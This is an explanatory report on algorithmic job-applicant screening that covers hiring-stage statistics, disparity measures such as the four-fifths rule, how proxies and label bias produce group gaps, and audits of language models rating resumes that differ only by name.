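# Algorithmic screening of job applicants and group disparity across the stages of hiring

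## How do automated tools decide who gets an interview?

Algorithmic screening is the use of software to filter, score or rank job applicants before a person decides whom to interview. The software can be a simple rule that rejects anyone without a degree, or a program that holds a half-hour conversation with each applicant and grades the answers. Employers use it because they receive more applications than recruiters can read. Researchers, regulators and courts are interested in these tools because they may pass people of different races, sexes or ages at different rates, and applicants rejected at this stage are seldom reconsidered.

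Screening is only the first of several stages of selection. A gap between groups at this stage may widen, shrink or disappear by the time the employer makes an offer, so it helps to look at all the stages first.

### From advertisement to offer

Take one applicant for a job at a technology company. The employer advertises the post online. The applicant uploads a resume, which goes into an applicant tracking system, the database in which employers manage applications. Screening then settles whether anyone will talk to this person at all. Those who pass have a first interview, then usually further ones, and a few receive an offer. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, give average counts for a typical posting, taken from the hiring records of eight US technology firms:

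| Step | Enter | Pass | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 233 | 36 | 15% |
| First interview | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Later interviews and offer | 7 | 2 | 29% |

Of 233 applicants, two get an offer, which is fewer than one in a hundred. Screening is where 197 of them leave, when the employer knows least about them. Those who reach the first interview still have only about one chance in eighteen of an offer.

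The number of applications per position varies widely. The positions studied in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) drew 2,404 applications on average. One advertisement for a junior software engineer drew 34,493, according to *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025).

For most purposes, hiring can be divided into two stages. The *screening stage* is the first selection, which decides who goes forward to a human interview. The people who pass it form the *shortlist*. In the *interview stage*, people interview the shortlist and choose whom to hire. In the technology firms' figures, screening reduces 233 applicants to 36, and interviews reduce those 36 to 2.

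Parasurama and Ipeirotis simplify the hiring process by analysing only screening and the first interview. They argue that if every later round passes men and women at equal rates, the gender mix of those who pass the first interview will match that of those who get offers. A biased final panel would break this assumption. Treating every round from the first interview to the hire as one stage avoids the assumption, but doesn't show which round produced a gap.

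### What each tool takes in and puts out

The crudest tools are filters that a recruiter sets by hand. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, describes two kinds of criteria: things an applicant must have, such as a professional licence, and things they must not have, such as a criminal record. The filter checks a field on a form or a line on a resume and returns yes or no. Among the surveyed employers that used software to filter or rank applicants, 48% filtered applicants for middle-skills jobs on employment gaps of more than six months. Such a rule treats a gap the same way whether it came from idleness, a difficult pregnancy or a military spouse's relocation.

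Resume matching produces a number instead. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out the usual steps. Software parses the resume (that is, extracts its contents into a standard form), converts it and the job description into lists of numbers, scores how well the two fit, and ranks the applicants by score. A common score is cosine similarity. If *a* is the list for the resume and *b* the list for the job description, then

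$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

With plain word counts, the similarity score runs from 0, when the documents share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. An applicant who did the right work but described it in different words scores badly.

Other matching tools learn from past decisions. The developer trains a model on old resumes and a record of which ones recruiters advanced, and the model estimates how likely a recruiter is to advance a new one. Parasurama and Ipeirotis note that LinkedIn's tool for recruiters works this way because LinkedIn cannot see how people perform once hired. A high score from such a model therefore predicts a recruiter's decision rather than the applicant's job performance.

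A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can replace the scoring formula. The employer's software gives the model the resume, the job description and an instruction, and the model returns a rating or a recommendation. According to Zhao and Wei's (2026) review of the field, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, these models can also reorder an existing shortlist and explain their ratings criterion by criterion. Zhao and Wei warn against treating all these outputs as one "AI match score", because estimating whether someone meets the stated requirements is a different task from predicting whether an employer will respond.

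The methods described so far rely on a document the applicant wrote, possibly with a language model's help and possibly with some exaggeration, whereas tests and interviews provide new evidence.

Game-based tests assess applicants by their behaviour. The vendor pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained, had applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 produced "recommend" and scores below it "do not recommend", although some clients saw three colours or five tiers. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. The company reused each applicant's gameplay for 330 days, so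 one bad session also counted in applications to other pymetrics clients during that time.

In an asynchronous interview, the applicant records audio or video answers to set questions with no interviewer present. A recruiter may review the recordings later, or software may score them. Some systems score non-verbal cues as well as the words.

In an AI interview, software questions the applicant in a live conversation. Aka and colleagues studied the version sold by micro1, a recruitment platform where two of them work. The software draws up a list of skills from the job description, asks an opening question about each, and generates follow-ups from the answers. The conversation takes 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task for technical jobs. A language model then rates each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Recruiters receive those ratings, an overall score from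 0 to 100, an automated proctoring score, and a link to the video and transcript, which they mostly don't open. Despite its name, an AI interview used this way belongs to the screening stage, because it comes before the recruiter draws up the shortlist.

### Where a person still decides

People nearly always decide who gets a job offer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes a process in which recruiters review the shortlist and human-resources staff make the final decision, partly because the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. This human involvement is less reassuring about rejections than about hires, because an applicant whom the software leaves off the shortlist never reaches the people who make the final decision. Zhao and Wei therefore use separate labels for systems that only recommend, systems that automate an intermediate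 decision and systems that automate the final one.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, tells applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that if a score falls below a set threshold, the employer may reject the application before a recruiter can review it.

How often that happens depends largely on the number of applications. In one of the experiments by Aka and colleagues, no recruiter had more than 266 candidates, few enough to read each application in detail. In the other, recruiters received thousands of applications and had to do some filtering by score. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, arguing that nobody can read 2,404 applications for one post. They did not observe what employers did next, but the inference is fair for large employers. It would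 be too strong for smaller pools, since they cite earlier work in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

Employers may not know whether a person or the tool is making the decision. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (Carter, *Recruitment Rewired*, 2026). Most thought their tools only supported a human decision. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the regulator concluded that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's own wording, quoted in Chambers's *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, is more cautious: many employers "are likely relying on solely automated decisions as part of this process".

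### How many employers use these tools

In December 2025, 27% of organisations surveyed for *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026) used AI in recruiting, and 39% used it somewhere in human resources. SHRM, the trade association for human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them according to the main text, or 1,722 according to the methodology note. It did not weight the sample, so the percentages describe SHRM's panel better than they describe employers at large. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also receive the most applications, so the share of applications that pass through such software is probably higher than the share of employers that use it.

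Bommasani and colleagues, and Aka and colleagues, repeat a much higher figure: over 90% of employers screen applicants with algorithms or AI. It comes from *Hidden Workers*, for which Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020, all at firms with 50 or more staff. Of these, 63% said their firm had a recruitment management system (75% in the United States). The shares that used the system to filter or rank applicants were 94% for middle-skills jobs and 92% for high-skills jobs, but these must be shares of the firms that had a system. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) correctly reports them that way. Multiplying them by 63% shows that just under 60% of all the firms surveyed used such a system to filter or rank applicants.

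The question also covered filtering without AI, such as a yes-or-no rule about degrees. As a rough check, The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) gives the EU statistics agency's estimate that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025.

### How to measure a gap

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its candidates who pass a given stage. Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a post, and that screening passes 60 of the men and 21 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 21/30, or 0.70. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, which is why people call this the *four-fifths rule*. (How courts and agencies use it is a separate matter.)

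Small numbers can produce a low ratio by luck. *Adverse impact* therefore requires two things: an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. The test that Bommasani and colleagues apply is

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applicants, and $p$ the selection rate of both groups together. The difference counts as significant if $z$, ignoring its sign, is at least 1.96, a level that chance alone would reach about one time in twenty. In the example $p$ is 0.27 and $z$ comes to 1.66. The ratio fails the four-fifths rule, yet there is no adverse impact. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, $z$ would be 5.2 and there would be.

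The impact ratio can also obscure large differences in failure rates when most applicants pass a stage. If 95% of men and 80% of women pass, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though women fail four times as often as men.

None of these measures shows why a gap exists, and US law distinguishes two ways one can arise. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of group membership, as when an employer deducts points from every woman's score. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effect. The six-month employment-gap filter is neutral on its face, so a challenge to it would depend on whether it removes one group at a far higher rate than another and whether the employer really needs it.

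A gap in outcomes between groups is a reason to investigate a screening tool, but it does not prove that the tool is unfair. The groups may have differed in relevant experience, or the tool may have rewarded something irrelevant to the job that one group has more of, or it may have scored equally good applicants from different groups differently. Records of who passed cannot distinguish these explanations without an independent measure of how good the applicants were, which Bommasani and colleagues, for instance, did not have. Equal selection rates do not prove that a tool is fair either, since a better-qualified group that passes at the same rate as everyone else may be held to a higher standard.

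Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown applicant quality by inventing the applicants. In a *correspondence study*, they write fictitious resumes with equivalent qualifications, randomly vary a signal of group membership, most often the name, and send the applications to real vacancies. They then count *callbacks*, which are positive responses from the employer, usually invitations to interview. Because the signal is assigned at random, a difference in callback rates too large to be chance must come from employers' reaction to it. The largest such study in the United States, by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies between October 2019 and April 2021. The method measures only the first stage of hiring, because invented applicants cannot attend interviews, and it is hard to use where screening requires someone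 to play games or talk to a machine. When an application gets no callback, researchers also cannot tell whether a recruiter or software rejected it.

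## How can a screening tool create group gaps without being told anyone's group?

Gaps between groups can appear even when an employer withholds race, sex and age from a screening tool and removes names from resumes. The gaps may come from the examples used to train the model, clues to an applicant's group elsewhere in the resume, rules a recruiter sets, or how few applicants the employer lets through.

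### Learning from past decisions

A developer who trains a model has to choose an outcome for it to predict, called the *label*. If the label is a recruiter's past decision, the model will reproduce the recruiter's preferences, a problem known as *label bias*.

Suppose recruiters used to advance 30% of men and 20% of women with equally good resumes, and that men and women applied in equal numbers. A model that receives only the content of a resume, $x$, will estimate

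$$P(\text{advance} \mid x) = 0.30 \, P(\text{man} \mid x) + 0.20 \, P(\text{woman} \mid x)$$

For a resume with no hint of the applicant's sex, the estimate is 25%. If the resume mentions a college softball team, and 90% of the applicants who mention softball are women, the estimate falls to 21%, even if the applicant is a man. Mentioning a baseball team raises it to 29% if 90% of the applicants who mention baseball are men.

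The best-known case is a tool that Amazon abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on accounts from five anonymous people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, which recognised some 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. Amazon trained it on resumes it had received over ten years, mostly from men.

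By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of applicants for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants for IT jobs shared, and gave higher ratings to resumes with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' resumes. Amazon edited the models to be neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure whether other terms were having the same effect. It disbanded the team by early 2017. The models had also often recommended unqualified people and given almost random results.

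Dastin does not report how large the gap was or what label the models learned to predict. Two later accounts offer explanations that may be right but are not in Dastin's story. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, write that the model had learned from hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. Goodman's commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, suggests that few existing Amazon engineers had attended the two colleges.

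The missing detail matters because a shortage of women in the training data does not always produce a penalty. If the label was "hired or not", and Amazon had hired 10% of male applicants and 10% of female applicants, the word "women's" would not have helped predict who was hired, however few women applied. If the models scored how closely a new resume resembled the old ones, the shortage alone could have produced the penalty.

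It is also unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

Labels other than recruiters' decisions have their own faults. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) gives the example of employee tenure. If women leave a firm sooner because it offers poor parental leave, a model trained to predict long tenure will score women lower even if they do the job equally well. Zhao and Wei point out that records of clicks and replies combine whether an applicant was qualified, whether the recruiter liked them and whether the recruiter ever saw them.

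### What a resume reveals without a name

The softball team is a *proxy*, an input that predicts group membership without directly recording it. Removing names and pronouns leaves many proxies in place, and several studies have measured how much these reveal about an applicant's group.

Parasurama and Sedoc had 709,000 resumes from applicants to eight US technology firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender. They trained models to tell men's resumes from women's. Men and women tend to have different occupations, which would make this too easy, so the researchers first paired each man with a woman of similar experience, education and skills. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the correct order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

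| Removed from the resume | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names and contact details | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a neural language model | 0.82 |

The stronger model recovered most of what the deletions had hidden. Its most predictive words included "scout" and "forklift" for men, and "ballet" and "Wellesley" (a women's college) for women. Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the most predictive terms, and could lower the score to about 0.70 before a separate screening model became worse at predicting callbacks. That figure is probably too low, because they did not retrain the gender model after each deletion, and a retrained model might have used clues that the original did not.

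Large language models can infer an applicant's ethnicity and gender from other details in a resume, without any special training. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless resumes for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. They then asked language models to identify each applicant's ethnicity and gender. On F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, the models scored at least 0.93 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. Languages alone revealed ethnicity, but identifying gender took a combination of weaker clues. One model scored 0.47 for gender with languages only, 0.77 with activities added and 0.98 with everything. Human volunteers did about as well, as one would expect, since the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical clues.

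Even if an employer deletes the languages from resumes, a model may still be able to infer applicants' ethnic backgrounds. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested this by giving all 620 of their Australian resumes the same language line and varying only the prose about community work and interests. Nine models identified the correct background, out of five, 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit. When the clues were faint, accuracy ranged from 9% for the worst model to 69% for the best, compared with 20% for random guessing.

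Even when a model can identify an applicant's background, that background may not affect its scores. Chen and Xiao found almost no effect, with any difference common to the minority groups below 0.13 points out of 100. Tan and colleagues, however, found an average gap of six or seven percentage points between the best- and worst-treated groups, with Chinese men usually at the top and Malay and Indian women near the bottom.

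Some of this disagreement may come from the design of the tests. Chen and Xiao show that forcing a model to choose between two near-identical resumes can produce an impact ratio as low as 0.39, and that the gap disappears when the model may declare a tie. But Tan and colleagues allowed ties and swapped the order of the resumes, so forced choice cannot explain their result. Their clues were stronger and included languages, and their resumes had deliberate weaknesses that left room for scores to change. In the Australian study, most models shortlisted everybody, so there could hardly have been a gap in shortlisting. Leakage is well established, but its effect on scores seems to depend on the model and the resumes.

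Writing software can also introduce a proxy. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write resumes from 30 anonymous German job profiles, attaching various names to each profile. The researchers then removed the names and neutralised gendered word forms. A simple classifier could still tell whether the name had been male or female 62% to 88% of the time, depending on the language model and its settings. Much of the signal came from near-synonyms for "specialist": the models used the neutral *Fachkraft* more often for women, and *Fachmann* or *Profi* more often for men. It was almost impossible to tell whether the name had been German or Turkish. Applicants can avoid the problem by leaving their names out of the prompt.

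### Copying the current staff

Some developers, such as pymetrics with its games, look for applicants who resemble the current staff instead of using past decisions. The scores can then reflect the make-up of that workforce.

Suppose 90% of the staff in a role are men, while the comparison group is half men and half women. A trait unrelated to the job occurs in 60% of men and 40% of women. It will then occur in 58% of the staff but only 50% of the comparison group, so the model will count it in an applicant's favor, and women will score lower on average. This can happen even if no recruiter discriminated, since the staff may be mostly men because mostly men applied.

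Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics's records, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the firms' existing workforces "likely aren't very diverse to begin with". This was a guess, since her data did not cover those workforces. She also suspected that behaviour in the games was a proxy for race. One game measures risk-taking, and someone at the poverty line may have good reason to be more cautious than someone who has never missed a meal.

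Amazon's later screening tool reportedly works in a similar way. According to the recruitment trade article *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign*, published by ERE, it selects applications that resemble the resumes of high-performing employees. Using high performers is better than using everyone, but they are still people the company chose to hire. A leaked internal paper from 2021 said the model was "not evidencing adverse impact". Amazon says it tests its hiring systems for fairness, but its public account gives no figures by group.

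### Scores that are less accurate for one group

A tool can also disadvantage a group when its training data includes less about that group. For example, a model trained mostly on domestic resumes has little data about the foreign universities and employers listed on an immigrant's resume, so its estimate of the applicant's skill stays close to the average.

For example, suppose that immigrants and natives have the same average skill and the same spread of skill. The model's score has a correlation of 0.9 with true skill for natives and 0.6 for immigrants. The employer interviews everyone whose estimated skill is at least one standard deviation above the average. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) About 13.3% of natives and 4.8% of immigrants pass, an impact ratio of 0.36. A native whose true skill is 1.5 standard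 deviations above the average has a 71% chance of passing, while an equally skilled immigrant has a 17% chance.

With a lenient cutoff, one standard deviation below the average, the gap reverses. Then 87% of natives pass, compared with 95% of immigrants, because the model cannot identify the weak immigrants either. So the direction of the gap depends on how selective the employer is.

This calculation assumes that the tool gives cautious estimates when it has little information. If it reports noisy scores without adjusting them, the noise spreads out the immigrants' scores. Too many immigrants then pass a strict cutoff, and more of them pass by mistake.

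### Rules set by recruiters

A filter can affect groups unequally even if it uses no training data. If 10% of the men and 25% of the women who apply have an employment gap of more than six months, the rule against such gaps passes 90% of the men and 75% of the women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is then 0.83. If 30% of the women have such a gap, the ratio drops to 0.78.

Minimum tenure works the same way. Requiring applicants to have spent three years in their last job excludes people who moved for a spouse's career, and in an occupation that women have only recently entered in large numbers, it will exclude more women than men. A maximum on years of experience would instead exclude older applicants.

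An employer can at least easily check which applicants each of these rules removes and whether the job requires the rule. That is much harder with a model that weighs thousands of terms.

### Why a strict cutoff widens the gap

The same difference in scores can have a small or a large effect on who passes, depending on where the employer sets the cutoff. Suppose that two groups have bell-shaped (normal) distributions of scores with equal spread, and that their averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart. This is a small difference, and the two curves overlap almost entirely. If the cutoff is $c$ standard deviations above the higher group's average, the impact ratio is

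$$\frac{1-\Phi(c+0.2)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

where $\Phi(c)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $c$.

| Higher group passes | Lower group passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.9% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 15% | 10.8% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.58 |

The ratio of the groups' pass rates drops below 0.8 once the higher-scoring group's pass rate is under about 36%, even though the applicants and their scores have not changed. The two groups are almost equally represented near the middle of the curves, but the lower-scoring group makes up a smaller share of the people who pass as the cutoff rises.

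Employers with many applicants have to use strict cutoffs. The technology firms described earlier passed 15% at screening. An employer that interviewed 36 of 2,404 applicants would pass 1.5%. At that cutoff, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would produce a ratio of about 0.6.

Large numbers of applicants also make it easier to show that a gap is not due to chance. With 500 applicants in each group, this example does not amount to adverse impact at either a 50% or a 5% pass rate. At 50%, the difference is statistically significant ($z$ = 2.5) but the ratio is above 0.8. At 5%, the ratio is below 0.8 but the difference is not significant ($z$ = 1.4). With 2,000 applicants in each group, $z$ at the 5% pass rate rises to 2.8 and both conditions are met. High-volume screening therefore tends to produce low ratios and enough data to show that they are not due to chance. The 0.8 threshold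 is not absolute. Under the federal guideline, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), smaller differences may also count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant.

### Deleting the group and constraining the ratio

Deleting the group field does little to reduce these effects, because none of them depends on it. The model in the softball example never had the field and still gave some applicants 21% and others 29%.

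Deleting group membership from the data can make a gap harder to correct. If the developer had included sex in the training data, the model would have captured the recruiters' preference as a weight on sex itself and given softball no weight. The developer could then have scored everyone as if they were of the same sex, and every applicant in the example would have received the same estimate. An employer that keeps no record of group membership also cannot calculate each group's selection rate.

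Some vendors instead limit the gap in outcomes between groups. According to *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, pymetrics said that before deploying a model, it checked the model's lowest impact ratio against the four-fifths rule and retrained the model if necessary.

Such a check guarantees only that the model met the rule for the people in the test data, at the cutoff used in the test. For the two groups whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart, the model complies at a 50% pass rate, with a ratio of 0.84. If the employer then interviews only the top 5%, the ratio falls to 0.65. If the employer starts advertising somewhere else, and the group averages among the new applicants are 0.4 standard deviations apart, the ratio is 0.69 even at the original cutoff.

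A model can also pass the developer's test by chance. With 100 people from each group, a true ratio of 0.84 can easily come out anywhere between 0.62 and 1.14, so a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will sometimes end up with one that passed by luck. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the pymetrics positions they could test, despite the company's efforts, but their data do not show which of these causes was responsible.

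Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, warn that using such a test as a training target also gives developers an incentive to game it. They can easily raise the ratio by recommending more people, as the table shows. The vendor's model then passes the test, but the employer still has to shorten the list by some other means. A developer could also meet the target by passing members of the lower-scoring group at random, which would not help the best applicants in that group.

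### When a gap reflects real differences in skill

Employers and vendors can reply that some gaps reflect real differences in skill. If the women who apply for a job have on average two years' less experience than the men with the software it requires, a good test of that skill will show a gap, and closing the gap would mean passing over better applicants. The objection is reasonable, and the arithmetic above does not rule it out.

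Tan and colleagues consider a version of this objection to their own results. Membership of a robotics club suggests that an applicant is male, but it may also suggest technical ability. They doubt that this explains much, because the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. They also varied only the stated language, for jobs that required no particular language, and the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tried. This is good evidence about those models, but not much evidence about a tool that scores work experience.

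To settle the matter for a particular tool, an employer needs to know how people with different scores go on to perform in the job. It can then fit the equation

$$\text{performance} = a + b \cdot \text{score} + c \cdot \text{group} + d \cdot (\text{score} \times \text{group})$$

where *group* is 1 for members of the lower-scoring group and 0 for everyone else. If $b$ is positive and $c$ and $d$ are both close to zero, a given score predicts the same performance whoever the applicant is, which supports the employer's case. If $c$ is positive and $d$ is close to zero, members of the lower-scoring group do better than their scores predict, and the tool underrates them. If $d$ is negative, the score says less about them than about others.

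The measure of performance also has to be sound. Supervisors' ratings may carry the same bias as recruiters' decisions, and if they do, the equation would make a biased tool look fair. Sales, error rates or marked samples of work are safer measures where the job allows them.

Most available evidence doesn't meet this standard. Amazon reports that candidates who reach interviews through its matching technology are 24% more likely to get a positive interview result, but this shows agreement with interviewers, not job performance. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a screening model that predicts callbacks. They could remove some of the gendered information without making its predictions worse, which suggests that this part was irrelevant to recruiters, but we still don't know whether the rest was relevant to the work. Zhao and Wei point out more generally that a better fit to a company's past records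 does not prove that a model hires better people.

The employer also needs performance data on people with low scores, whom it would normally reject. In her interview with Smith, Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. For a single post with 2,404 applicants, a 1% subset would be 24 people, too few to compare groups even if the employer hired them all. An employer or vendor would have to combine results from many similar posts.

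## How do language models rate resumes that differ only in the applicant's name?

A correspondence study is much easier to run on a language model than on an employer. The researcher gives the model the same resume under two names, each typical of a different group, and compares the answers. There are no callbacks to wait for, and one study can cover tens of thousands of pairs.

The results conflict. The best-known test, from 2024, found that models mostly favoured resumes with white-associated names. Most tests of newer models have found small gaps in favour of Black applicants and women, or no gap.

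### Embedding models and the 85% figure

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which produce the lists of numbers used in resume matching. The researchers added a name to the top of each of 554 resumes and compared the resumes with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Every surname was Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. The first names came from lists of 20 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The 10% of resumes most similar to each job description formed its shortlist, and the researchers tested whether each group had an equal share of the places.

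Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests for race, and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of the tests for gender, and women's in 11.1%. (The race percentages cannot all be simple counts out of 27, since 8.6% of 27 is 2.3.)

These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. A test counts the same whether white names took 52% of the places or 90%, so the 85.1% does not mean that 85% of the shortlisted resumes had white names, or that a white applicant had an 85% chance of beating an equally qualified Black one. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a summary for the Brookings Institution by Wilson and Caliskan (2025), is easy to misread in this way because it reports that, compared with white men's names, Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time". The 0% means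 that white men's names had the advantage in all 27 tests, which could happen even if Black men's names took nearly half the places in each.

Wilson and Caliskan plot the differences in selection rates but do not state them in the text, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was. Their tests could detect very small differences. If each test pooled the shortlists for all the job descriptions in an occupation, as their account implies, the smallest test covered about 4,750 shortlist places, and a split of 51.5% to 48.5% would have been significant. That split corresponds to selection rates of 10.3% and 9.7%, an impact ratio of 0.94.

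Which group the models favored also depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, a ratio chosen to match the relative sizes of the two populations. When the researchers instead chose white names that were about as common as the Black names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The main test may be more realistic, because real white applicants tend to have more common names, but the models seem to have responded at least partly to how common a name was. The frequency counts are also crude, because the white names included May, Hope and Grant, which are ordinary words too.

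Other embedding models have the information they would need to treat men and women differently. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) found that all nine models it examined encode a good deal about gender, even after the researchers removed explicit cues from the text.

### Fourteen chat models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger test on models that follow written instructions. They adapted the design that Kline, Rose and Walters had used on employers. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the United States, they created four pairs of fictitious applicants, or 24,024 pairs. Applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The researchers instructed the model to act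 as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the applicant should get a phone screen. To test for gender differences, they compared 48,048 pairs, each made up of a man and a woman of the same race.

Only the pairs in which the two applicants get different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo passed the white applicant and rejected the Black one in 953 pairs, and did the opposite in 443. The gap is therefore

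$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

In the table, a positive gap favours white applicants or men. Brackets mark gaps that could easily be zero.

| Model | Share passed (race test) | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
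| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
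| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants and men. Of the 13 models released from 2024 on, nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women.

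Most of these gaps are small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest race gap, with an impact ratio of about 0.93. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which passed about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79. With so many pairs, that would count as adverse impact against men. GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio for race is about 0.98, but it passed nearly everyone, rejecting about 10% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones.

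Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations. They suggest that it comes from the training developers give a model after it learns to predict text, which includes teaching it to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after that training, and the older generation consists of one model. They also infer a movement towards neutrality from OpenAI's models, which went from +2.12 to −0.61 to no clear gap. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black applicants.

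They argue for a common cause partly because models that favour one disadvantaged group tend to favour the other. The correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both figures, but roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Rated higher, paid less

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) fits less well with a simple reversal. It tested LLaMA 2, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper draws on a 2024 master's thesis, and most of the models date from 2023. It combined 120 real resumes with men's and women's names, or with neutral names followed by pronouns, and asked the models separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them.

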